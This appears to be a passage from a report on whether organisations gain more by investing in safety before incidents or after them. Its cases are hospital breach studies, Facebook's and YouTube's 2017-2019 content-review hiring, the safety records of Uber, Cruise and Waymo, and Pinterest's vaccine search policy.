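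*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's work among the studies that used this method but does not repeat their analysis, so their conclusion may still be right. It applies an improved method to liver transplants and finds no direct evidence that surgical failures led to better results. If organisations often fail to learn from their own accidents, waiting for an accident provides less useful information than the option argument assumes.

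### Early and late spending in American hospitals

American healthcare offers an unusually good comparison of early and late spending, because the law requires organisations to disclose breaches and detailed records exist of the security products they use. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) gives the full analysis of the 2,386 organisations in Johnson's comparison. The data date from 2005–2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary of the paper. The paper's categories of proactive and reactive spending correspond roughly to anticipatory and incident-driven investment.

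Kwon and Johnson used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how quickly organisations reach an event, in this case a breach:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate of breaches at time t, and each x is a characteristic such as spending or size. Increasing x₁ by one unit multiplies the rate by exp(β₁), the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.96 means the rate is 4% lower, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

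The results below come from the model version that measures spending in estimated dollars, using 3,982 observations. The interaction rows show how the effect of spending changed under legal pressure.

| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---:|---|
| Proactive spending, per unit | 0.960 | Yes |
| Reactive spending, per unit | 0.998 | No |
| Legal pressure | 0.212 | Yes |
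| Proactive spending × legal pressure | 1.032 | Yes |
| Reactive spending × legal pressure | 1.016 | No |

Each additional unit of early spending was associated with a breach rate about 4% lower, while late spending made no detectable difference. The appendix gives no unit for the spending, so these figures can be used to compare early and late spending but not to estimate the effect of each dollar. Kwon and Johnson estimated the dollar amounts by multiplying the security products each organisation had by average prices and by its size, using figures such as $354.50 per user over three years for intrusion-detection software.

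The estimates in the table do not firmly establish that a unit of early spending achieves more than a unit of late spending. The 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors overlap, running from about 0.93 to 0.99 for proactive spending and from about 0.96 to 1.04 for reactive spending.

In another version of the model, which compares proactive and reactive investors directly, proactive investors had a 94% lower breach rate where there was no legal pressure. Timing alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Reactive investors have, by definition, already had a breach, and whatever made them vulnerable to it may remain.

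Legal pressure weakened the link between early spending and fewer breaches. Under such pressure, another unit of proactive spending was associated with a fall of only about 1% (0.960 × 1.032 ≈ 0.99). Temple University's summary suggests that organisations facing a mandate may focus on meeting its terms instead of analysing their own threats.

That does not make the mandates harmful, because legal pressure itself was associated with a 79% lower breach rate (a ratio of 0.212). In a model of this form, however, that figure applies to organisations with no measured spending. Mandates may have helped the least prepared organisations more than those that would have spent anyway.

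Temple University also lists smaller breaches and lower notification costs among the benefits of early spending. The effects were larger across a state than within a single organisation, which suggests that one organisation's security partly protects others. Each organisation therefore has a reason to spend too little, because others receive some of the benefit.

Angst, Block and colleagues, in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, reached a less encouraging result with a larger sample. They followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 breaches. They found no direct reduction in breaches at hospitals with more security technology, though they had expected one. Over time, spending reduced breaches only at the hospitals they classed as substantive adopters of technology, not at the symbolic ones, which adopt it more for appearances.

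Hospitals that were older, smaller, for-profit or part of a smaller hospital group were more likely to be symbolic adopters. Teaching hospitals were more likely to be substantive adopters, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Even substantive adopters had to wait for results while they trained staff and fitted the technology into existing routines. A hospital that bought the same products just after a breach would face that delay too.

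Because nobody can directly observe whether a hospital takes its purchases seriously, Angst and colleagues inferred the two groups from each hospital's pattern of breaches over time and from characteristics such as age and ownership. This makes the argument partly circular, because hospitals with a worsening record were more likely to count as symbolic adopters. The finding is good evidence that the same spending goes with different results at different hospitals, but weaker evidence that symbolic adoption is the reason.

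The two hospital studies are compatible. Kwon and Johnson's 4% is an average, so the effect could be larger at hospitals that used their tools well and small or absent at the others. Their result on legal pressure is also consistent with symbolic adoption, since a hospital that buys security to satisfy a regulator may have less interest in making it work.

### Do better-run organisations simply spend earlier?

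A well-managed hospital probably buys security early, trains its staff and keeps its software up to date. All of these habits would then contribute to its low breach rate. A badly run hospital that copied only the early purchase might gain very little.

Kwon and Johnson corrected statistically for the fact that organisations choose when to invest. Such a correction helps only if it captures the relevant differences between organisations, and management quality is hard to measure. *Data security crisis in universities* (2023), which reviews later research, mentions a study in which executives' IT expertise influenced the data breaches their firms reported. An executive with that expertise might both buy security earlier and use it better.

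The bias may also work against early spenders. In Kwon and Johnson's model, larger organisations had higher breach rates, as did academic ones. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* also found that breached hospitals were larger, and explained that larger hospitals have more staff and devices for attackers to reach. If large organisations also tend to invest early, a comparison that ignored size would make early spending look less effective than it is.

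A better test would use organisations that had to spend early for reasons unrelated to how well they were managed. A law that took effect at different times in different states might make this possible. But Kwon and Johnson's results suggest that extra spending achieves less under legal pressure, so such a test could underestimate the value of choosing to spend early.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 companies listed in the United States over eight years and found that technology spending and breaches each influenced the other. Spending on security measures alone did not reliably prevent breaches, and the study concluded that firms also needed to be more aware of threats and the defences against them. *Data security crisis in universities* also reports mixed findings, including evidence that the effect of security spending depends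 on how an organisation adopts digital technology. Early spending seems to help some organisations, but these studies cannot show how much an average company would gain by spending earlier.

Most hospitals would learn very slowly if they waited for their own breaches. Angst and colleagues' figures imply roughly one breach per hospital every 50 years, but about 100 a year across the whole sample. By studying other hospitals' breaches and its own near misses, a hospital could find out which dangers were real before it had a breach of its own.

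## Facebook and YouTube expand content review, 2017–2019

Waiting for an incident is less risky when a company can build its defences quickly afterwards. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, built some of its defences very quickly. In October 2017 it promised to double its safety and security staff to 20,000 by the end of 2018, and it finished 2018 with more than 30,000. Much of the growth came from content reviewers, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and most of them worked for outside firms. Reviewers were much better suited to some of the harms that had embarrassed Facebook than to others, and they were poorly suited to dealing with the Russian campaign that prompted the promise.

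### The killings on video

In April 2017 a video on Facebook showed a fatal shooting in Cleveland, Ohio. The following week, a father in Thailand broadcast himself live on the site killing his baby daughter. The Cleveland video stayed up for about two hours and the Thai one for 24 hours, according to Fox Business' *After Posting of Violent Videos, Zuckerberg Says Facebook Will Add Monitors*. On 3 May Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company would add 3,000 reviewers over the next year to the 4,500 it already had.

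Facebook had rushed out its live video tool the year before and did not scale it back. More reviewers could remove a video of a killing sooner, but they could not stop anyone from broadcasting one. Kate Klonick, a researcher at Yale Law School, told reporters that Facebook had taken almost ten years to reach 4,500 reviewers, and questioned whether it could maintain the quality of their decisions while training so many more. A commentary in Fortune (2017) called Facebook's promise to add reviewers "somewhat hollow" unless the company explained how it would carry it out.

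Facebook seems to have met its 12-month hiring target early. It told the Senate in January 2018 that its review teams had grown by 3,000 people in 2017. If it was counting from May, when it made the promise, the hiring took about eight months, but a count from January would include people hired before the promise.

### What Facebook knew about Russia, and when

The larger commitments followed a different scandal, in which the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used fake accounts to spread divisive posts and advertisements to Americans before and after the 2016 presidential election.

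| Date | Event | Time before the pledge of 20,000 |
|---|---|---:|
| June 2015 | The first of the Russian-linked advertisements runs | 28 months |
| March 2016 | Facebook's security staff notice Russian activity | 19 months |
| 9 December 2016 | The security chief briefs Zuckerberg and other executives | Nearly 11 months |
| September 2017 | Facebook tells the public about the advertisements | Under 2 months |
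| 30 October 2017 | The public learns that Russian-linked posts may have reached 126 million people | 1 day |

The two dates in 2016 come from Axios' *An Ugly Truth* (2021), a summary of a book by Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang of the New York Times. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, felt that he had been trying to raise the alarm for months. At the December briefing, Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, asked why she had not known about the special team Stamos had set up.

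Facebook has accepted that it was too slow to spot the interference, but it disputes part of this history. In its *New York Times Update* (2018), the company denied that it had known of Russian activity in spring 2016 and been slow to investigate. It said it had dealt with several Russian threats before the election, including a hacking group that used fake accounts to pass stolen information to journalists. In *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2018), Zuckerberg told senators that Facebook found the coordinated networks of fake accounts only after the election. So Facebook probably saw the first sign of Russian hackers in March 2016 and learned of the wider campaign later.

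The executives at the December briefing promised to put their best engineers on the investigation. That promise counts as anticipatory investment under this report's definitions because the public did not yet know what had happened on Facebook, although the company was reacting to a campaign its own staff had uncovered. Facebook began making public commitments nine months later.

Stamos (2017) disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and pages had bought roughly 3,000 advertisements on Facebook for about $100,000. On 21 September Zuckerberg announced nine steps in response. He promised to more than double the team working on election integrity and to add over 250 people across all the security and safety teams (LarrysWorld, *What Mark Zuckerberg said about Facebook and Russian election ads*). On 2 October Facebook promised to add more than 1,000 people to review advertisements (Fortune, *Facebook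 Says It Will Hire 1,000 People to Review Ads*, 2017).

Facebook made its biggest promise on 31 October 2017, when its top lawyer, Colin Stretch, told a Senate subcommittee that it would double its safety and security staff to 20,000. Frier (2017), in *Facebook says it will double its cyber safety and security staff*, reported that this total would include contract workers. It may also have included some of the hires Facebook had announced in May and early October, so adding the announcements together could count the same job twice.

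### Doubling in 14 months

Going from 10,000 to 20,000 people between the end of October 2017 and the end of 2018 meant a net gain of about 714 a month. As compound growth, the monthly rate is:

(20,000 / 10,000)^(1/14) − 1 ≈ 5.1%

Facebook had to hire more people than this because it also had to replace those who left. If a quarter of the staff left each year, a rate assumed for illustration, it would have needed to hire more than 1,000 people a month.

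Facebook beat its schedule. In September 2018, ten months after the pledge, Sandberg said in *Opening Statement to Congress* that the company had over 20,000 people working on safety and security. It had added an average of at least 1,000 a month.

| Date | Safety and security staff | Content reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| May 2017 | – | 4,500 |
| October 2017 | 10,000 | – |
| End of 2017 | about 14,000 | – |
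| April 2018 | about 15,000 | – |
| July 2018 | – | 7,500 |
| September 2018 | over 20,000 | – |
| December 2018 | over 30,000 | about 15,000 |
| November 2019 | over 35,000 | – |
| September 2021 | 40,000 | – |

All of these numbers come from Facebook, and they are not fully consistent. Facebook (2021) gave a figure of 10,000 for 2016, the same number Stretch gave for October 2017. But in the *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, Zuckerberg said the 14,000 at the end of 2017 was almost double the number a year earlier, which puts the 2016 figure at a little over 7,000. He was counting people in community operations, online operations and security, and the later totals may cover a wider group.

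The jump in late 2018 also looks too steep. Facebook (2018) gave a total of about 30,000 in mid-November, so the company would have added up to 10,000 people in ten weeks, around six times the pace it had promised. Facebook may have hired heavily before the American midterm elections, the September figure may have been out of date, or the company may have started counting more kinds of job.

Facebook's safety and security staff grew by about 114% in 2018, from 14,000 to 30,000. Its full-time employees grew by 42%, to more than 35,500, according to Facebook's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2018 Results Conference Call* (2019). Because safety staff grew by 16,000 and full-time employees by only about 10,500, at least 5,500 of the additional safety workers must have come from outside firms or from other jobs within Facebook.

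### How Facebook could hire so quickly

In *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers*, Osofsky (2019), who ran Facebook's global operations, credits the speed of the expansion to companies such as Accenture, Cognizant and Genpact. Osofsky writes that the review team had more than doubled in each of the previous two years and that most of the added reviewers worked full time for such partners. Accenture already had more than 450,000 employees in over 200 cities, so Facebook could use its offices and recruiters instead of opening offices and hiring recruiters itself. New York University's Stern School of Business describes the suppliers as the kind of firms that run call centres and billing departments.

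Training was also short. According to Silver (2018), in *Hard Questions*, new reviewers got at least 80 hours (two working weeks) with a live instructor and then practised on a replica of the real system. Assuming classes of 20, training 714 recruits a month would take only about 18 full-time instructors.

Content review is easy to divide among many people. Facebook's software sends each reported post to a team based on the post's language or the rule it may break. A reviewer in any country can judge a report of nudity, but a post in Tagalog goes to someone who reads the language. Each reviewer works through a queue alone, so two people can clear about twice as many posts as one. Product redesign, such as Microsoft's work on Windows in 2002, is harder to divide.

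### What the speed cost

Zuckerberg said on the November 2018 call that reviewers made "a fair number of mistakes". Many decisions depend on context, such as whether someone is using a racial slur to attack a person or to condemn the slur. Facebook began building an appeals process in 2018, and Zuckerberg said it had already corrected a significant number of errors.

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a New York University report, examined the results of outsourcing content review. VentureBeat reports Barrett's estimate that users and software flagged more than 3 million items a day. At the 10% error rate Facebook had reported, reviewers would make about 300,000 mistakes a day. This figure is rough because it assumes the same error rate for every kind of post. If 15,000 reviewers each worked five eight-hour shifts a week, they would have less than two minutes per item.

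A company that doubles its reviewers can either review twice as many posts or spend twice as long on each one, and only the second choice is likely to improve accuracy. Facebook (2018) denied setting quotas and said it encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed. It admitted that an outdated training document on Myanmar had remained in circulation after it banned an extremist group there, but said it had begun removing the group's content immediately.

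The work could also harm reviewers, who spend their shifts looking at reported posts, some of which show violence or child abuse. In 2018 Facebook had four clinical psychologists designing support programmes for reviewers around the world. Silver wrote that every reviewer could also talk to trained counsellors at work, and that the company screened applicants for their ability to cope with violent images.

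Selena Scola, a former moderator, sued Facebook in 2018, alleging that the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. In May 2020, Facebook agreed to settle the case for $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered more than 11,000 current and former moderators in the United States, so the average was under $5,000 each before legal fees.

Facebook was still improving its supervision of the outside firms after most of the hiring was over. Osofsky's February 2019 post announced regular audits, standard contracts and more discussions with reviewers. The firms already had to provide breaks and psychological support, and Facebook staff already visited their sites, but the company was only then making the terms consistent across all its contracts. According to Marketplace's *Can 15,000 moderate the content of 2 billion?* (2020), Barrett's report called on Facebook to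 double the number of moderators to about 30,000 and employ them directly.

### Reviewers and investigators

About half of the 30,000 people were reviewers. The rest were a mix of operations staff, engineers, investigators and others. The few figures for specialist staff are much smaller. In September 2017, Zuckerberg said Facebook would add just over 250 people across all its security and safety teams, and that this would more than double the election integrity team. That team must have had fewer than about 250 members before, unless Facebook also moved existing staff into it.

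This group mattered more for the problem the senators were asking about. Facebook closed the Russian accounts because the people behind them had lied about who they were. A reviewer who sees one reported post at a time is unlikely to notice that hundreds of accounts belong to the same organisation, but an investigator can compare the accounts' payments, login records and habits. Of the 2017 commitments, the 250 specialists and the 1,000 advertising reviewers were the most relevant to the Russian campaign. The 3,000 reviewers promised in May were suited to the violent videos, where the problem was how long reports waited for an answer.

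Some of the engineers came from other work. Zuckerberg told investors on 1 November 2017 that many teams would at least double their engineering work on security, in some cases by replacing product work with security work, VentureBeat reported. Microsoft had similarly reassigned Windows engineers in 2002, but Facebook kept developing new products. In July 2018 Zuckerberg said on Facebook's *Second Quarter 2018 Results Conference Call* (2018) that the company could have cut new product areas to pay for security but had decided against it.

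Meta (2022) reported over 15,000 reviewers at partner firms in January 2022, close to the total for all reviewers in late 2018. Overall safety staff grew by about 10,000 over the same period. Most of that growth was probably in safety work other than content review, though the two counts of reviewers do not cover exactly the same people.

Facebook reported in *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016, or roughly $2.7 billion a year. That annual figure equals about 5% of the company's 2018 revenue.

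### YouTube's promise

On 4 December 2017, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, similarly promised in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform* that Google, YouTube's owner, would bring the number of people working on content that might break its rules to over 10,000 in 2018.

YouTube expanded content review after two rounds of complaints from advertisers. Companies had boycotted it earlier in 2017 because their advertisements ran beside terrorist videos, and some withdrew again in November over videos of children, according to Axios' *Google plans to have 10,000 human content reviewers in 2018* (2017). A British newspaper had found big brands' advertisements beside innocent videos of children on which viewers had left sexual comments. YouTube removed 150,000 such videos in the week before Wojcicki's announcement, according to Inquirer's *10,000 Google staff set to police YouTube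 content*. Reporters had also found violence and swearing in videos on YouTube Kids.

Some coverage described the target as 10,000 new hires, including the WTXL headline *Google is hiring 10,000 content reviewers to clean up YouTube*. Wojcicki had promised a total of 10,000 across all of Google and had not said how many people already did this work. If Google already had 9,000, it would have needed to hire only about 1,000 more. YouTube later told Digital Trends that it had hired 10,000 people to moderate content and limited them to five hours of review a day.

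A workforce of that size could not watch everything. Users were uploading more than 400 hours of video a minute, or 576,000 hours a day, and watching it all once would take 72,000 people working eight hours every day. YouTube therefore trained software to find violent extremist videos, using decisions its staff made while reviewing nearly 2 million videos between June and December 2017. Wojcicki said the software had since done work that would have taken 180,000 people working 40 hours a week.

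### What set the dates

The events immediately before each commitment give some indication of its cause.

| Commitment | What came just before |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2017: Facebook promises 3,000 reviewers | Two widely reported killings on video |
| 21 September: Facebook promises more than 250 safety staff | Its disclosure of the Russian advertisements, with Congress investigating |
| 2 October: Facebook promises 1,000 advertising reviewers | Calls for regulation after the same disclosure |
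| 31 October: Facebook promises to reach 20,000 safety staff | News that Russian-linked posts may have reached 126 million people; the promise came during a Senate hearing |
| 4 December: YouTube promises more than 10,000 people | Advertisers' withdrawal and press reports about children's videos |

Public exposure preceded each expansion of content review, while the other pressures varied. Pressure from advertisers explains YouTube's timing well but not Facebook's. Facebook's revenue rose 47% to $10.3 billion in the quarter before its largest pledge, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook smashes earnings forecasts, but site abuse crackdown will hit profits* (2017).

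Pressure from Congress fits Facebook's autumn commitments best, since the company made the largest one at a hearing. Hearings cannot explain the May pledge, which Facebook made while the public was reacting to violent videos. In April 2018, shortly after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users, Zuckerberg told senators that Facebook would hire thousands more people to verify political advertisers and large pages. Those jobs may account for part of the difference between the 20,000 people Facebook promised and the 30,000 it reported at the end of the year.

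Germany's Network Enforcement Act probably had a narrower effect. The German cabinet approved the bill in April 2017, and parliament passed it at the end of June. From January 2018, its main duties required large social networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint or risk fines of up to €50 million. Meeting that deadline required reviewers who read German, and Facebook had a team of them in Essen by July 2018. The bill was already public when Facebook made its May pledge, so it may have influenced that decision. But the law does little to explain a worldwide team that worked in more than 50 languages, or a promise made to American senators four months after it passed.

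Pressure from staff seems to have prompted internal work at Facebook but not, by itself, a large commitment. Stamos's team had been investigating for more than a year when Facebook disclosed the advertisements. *Delay, Deny and Deflect* (Frenkel, Confessore and colleagues) describes Sandberg's anger in September 2017, after Stamos told board members that Facebook had not yet contained the problem. Staff still affected what happened later, because Congress and the press could question Facebook about the advertisements only after its investigators had found them.

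### Did the new staff reduce harm?

Facebook's evidence was mostly about the content it removed. Zuckerberg said that software had found almost 90% of the graphic violence the company acted on in the first quarter of 2018. Removing more posts before anyone reports them is useful, but this percentage doesn't measure how much violence people still saw. If Facebook removed 1,000 violent posts and its software had found 900 of them, the figure would be 90% whether the company had missed 100 other posts or 10,000.

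The same problem affects Facebook's count of more than 150 covert influence campaigns removed between 2017 and 2021. The number could rise because investigators improve or because more people try to run such campaigns. In his 2018 testimony, Zuckerberg also cited better protection of elections in France, Germany and Alabama. All three took place in 2017, before most of the promised staff had arrived, and he credited new software for the work in Alabama. In April 2018 Facebook removed more than 270 further pages and accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, so closing the first group eight months earlier had not ended the agency's activity.

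YouTube's figures on removal speed come closer to measuring harm, since fewer people are likely to see a video that is removed quickly. By December 2017, the company was removing nearly 70% of violent extremist content within eight hours of upload and nearly half within two. Wojcicki attributed the improvement to software, and the figures predate the staff increase planned for 2018.

Frenkel told PBS NewsHour in November 2018 that she wondered how much new security staff could change while the same executives ran Facebook. The October pledge may have been an attempt to head off regulation. Wilkins writes in *What Mark Zuckerberg Told Facebook Investors About Russian Meddling* that Facebook publicly said it was working with Congress on rules for political advertising, while the New York Times reported that its lobbyists were privately fighting them.

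The cost of Facebook's hiring suggests that the company wanted to do more than reassure legislators. Zuckerberg warned investors that the spending would significantly reduce profits, and the shares fell nearly 2% in after-hours trading. Facebook passed its hiring target months early and kept adding safety staff until at least 2021, although social media companies began making large cuts in 2022. The hiring may have both reassured Congress and helped remove violent videos sooner.

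Frenkel's doubt was about authority, which Facebook later tried to address. By 2021 it had placed safety specialists in product development teams and required products to pass an "Integrity Review" for possible abuse. With such a review, Facebook might have examined live video before launch, when it could still have changed the product to prevent some of the harmful content it later hired thousands of people to remove.

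## Self-driving cars and Pinterest: early spenders compared with late ones

Self-driving cars allow a closer comparison between early and late safety spending, because Uber, Cruise and Waymo built similar products in the same years. Uber created a safety department only after one of its test cars killed someone. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, appointed its first chief safety officer after it lost its permits because of a collision. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, did much of its safety work before any crisis of that kind. In social media, Pinterest, a site where people save and search for images, also acted early.

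### Uber before and after Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated and published the fullest account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

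The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also made the system wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The employee was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

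Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people at the time, but it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, assessed them as an extra duty. Every car had an inward-facing camera, so supervisors could check whether employees were watching the road, but they rarely reviewed the recordings. They knew that phones were a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 employees breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

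Uber had also removed a safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in each of its cars to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars, while Cruise and others kept two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019).

Uber's managers had some warning. In March 2017, one of its cars rolled onto its side in Arizona and Uber suspended testing there, though Morris (2017) reported in *Uber Suspends Arizona Self-Driving Tests after Crash* that another driver had failed to give way. Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, emailed executives about poorly trained backup drivers. He wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February", according to Corbett (2018) in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*. Uber therefore invested in its safety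 department in response to an incident, after its own staff had already described the risks.

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later with a different system.

| | March 2018 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations, as an extra duty | A separate department led by safety specialists |
| Employees in each car | One | Two |
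| Checks on attention | Supervisors rarely watched the recordings | A camera sounds an alert and notifies a supervisor |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while the car drove itself | On |
| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Besides hiring people, Uber now let any employee report a concern and ask for a halt to testing. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, its software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber told investigators in May 2019 that the full safety management system, covering everything from policy to regular audits, would take four to five years.

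In November 2019, Uber was still limiting its self-driving unit's public-road tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and in December 2020 it sold the unit to Aurora, a smaller competitor. Chapman and Hull (2020) reported in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that the unit was spending roughly $500 million a year and that investors had been urging Uber to reconsider. The sale valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). The crash contributed to the unit's troubles, as did a lawsuit from Waymo and the industry's realisation that self-driving cars would take much more time and money than it had expected.

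### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise later explained that the car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's leaders did not fully disclose the dragging to regulators or reporters. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits to run cars without drivers, and two days later Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide.

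Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers found no intentional deception, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). They attributed the omission to technical difficulties, poor leadership, uncoordinated procedures and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) pointed out that both companies were the firm's clients, and that its findings covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. Readers therefore cannot tell how far GM's expectations affected Cruise's decisions.

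Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff the following month. In February 2024 it appointed Steve Kenner as its first chief safety officer. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It moved the technology to cars for private owners.

Cruise is a less clear example of late spending than Uber. It had kept two people in its test cars when Uber had one, and the lawyers mainly criticised its judgement and openness, not a shortage of safety staff. A larger safety team might have corrected the software that moved the car, but to keep regulators' trust, Cruise mostly needed someone with the authority to insist on telling them the whole story on the first day.

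### What Waymo built first

Five years before the Tempe crash, Waymo found the same hazard in an internal test: people supervising a self-driving car stopped paying attention. In 2013 Google let employees use cars that drove themselves on highways while the employees supervised. Cameras inside the cars showed some of them using their phones and one asleep. John Krafcik, later Waymo's chief executive, said the company gave up on designs that relied on a person to take over and aimed for a car that needed no driver.

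Waymo decides when a self-driving car is ready by using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. For example, a company might want to show that it can safely carry passengers without a driver in one district at night. It divides that claim into smaller ones, such as that the car can detect people in dark clothing, that it can stop safely if a sensor fails, and that staff can reach a stranded passenger. Engineers attach test results to each claim, and they can see which claims still need work before launch because those have no evidence. The method can miss a danger that nobody thought of, since nobody will have gathered evidence about it.

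Waymo also expands in stages. It starts on closed courses and then moves to phased tests on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 but did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025.

Crash statistics could not have replaced this work, because serious crashes are too rare to guide an early launch. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about one crash causing serious injury or death every 4.8 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo (2023) published its early crash record after only one million miles, eight months before Cruise's collision. It counted two crashes of the kind that drivers would normally report to the police,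 and also included simulations of fatal crashes and tests of how well its cars avoided collisions.

### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

In 2025 the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted a study led by Waymo researchers that covered 56.7 million miles and compared 11 types of crash with human benchmarks. According to Waymo's summary, there were 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury-causing crashes at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier peer-reviewed comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.

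Waymo has since applied similar methods to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

In the first row, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

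Waymo takes the human rates from police records for the same cities and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because federal researchers estimate that people fail to report 32% of them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would still be large, at about 74%.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

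Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined individual crashes and found that Waymo's biggest weakness was stopping safely. One car had stopped on a freeway. Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not cover freeways, where the company has had some of its most serious recent problems.

### Waymo's recalls

In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. Waymo said that every car had corrected software by 17 November 2025, and it issued a formal recall the next month. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction, according to The Machine Record's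 *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

That shows a problem can continue long after a company installs a fix. The correction may still have helped, since Waymo's fleet grew by almost half over the following year.

Waymo's problems with freeway construction zones followed a similar course. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 cars that might drive into closed sections (Dent, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, 2026). On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere else.

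Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over incidents involving closed lanes. It counted 11 such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). As an immediate remedy, it kept the cars off freeways. A separate recall covered cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

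These incidents barely affect Waymo's crash rates, since nobody was hurt, but a car that enters a work zone at speed could kill several people at once. Waymo's early safety work evidently did not prepare its cars well enough for closed lanes, and its first repair failed. Still, Waymo could stop driving on freeways and keep operating on city streets, whereas Cruise had to halt its whole driverless service, partly because Waymo's cars had injured nobody in these incidents. Waymo's long record of safe driving on city streets probably also made regulators more willing to accept a narrower restriction.

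### Pinterest and vaccines

Pinterest banned harmful medical misinformation, including advice against vaccination, in 2017. In late 2018 it stopped showing any results for searches about vaccines. The Wall Street Journal drew wide attention to the change in February 2019.

Researchers found in 2015 that about three-quarters of a sample of Pinterest posts about vaccines were negative. Removing false posts one at a time would not have helped much, because there were few accurate ones to replace them. Pinterest's software also recommends images similar to those a person has already opened, so one misleading result could lead to many more. Ifeoma Ozoma, who worked on the company's public policy, argued that showing people nothing was better than leading them from one misleading post to the next.

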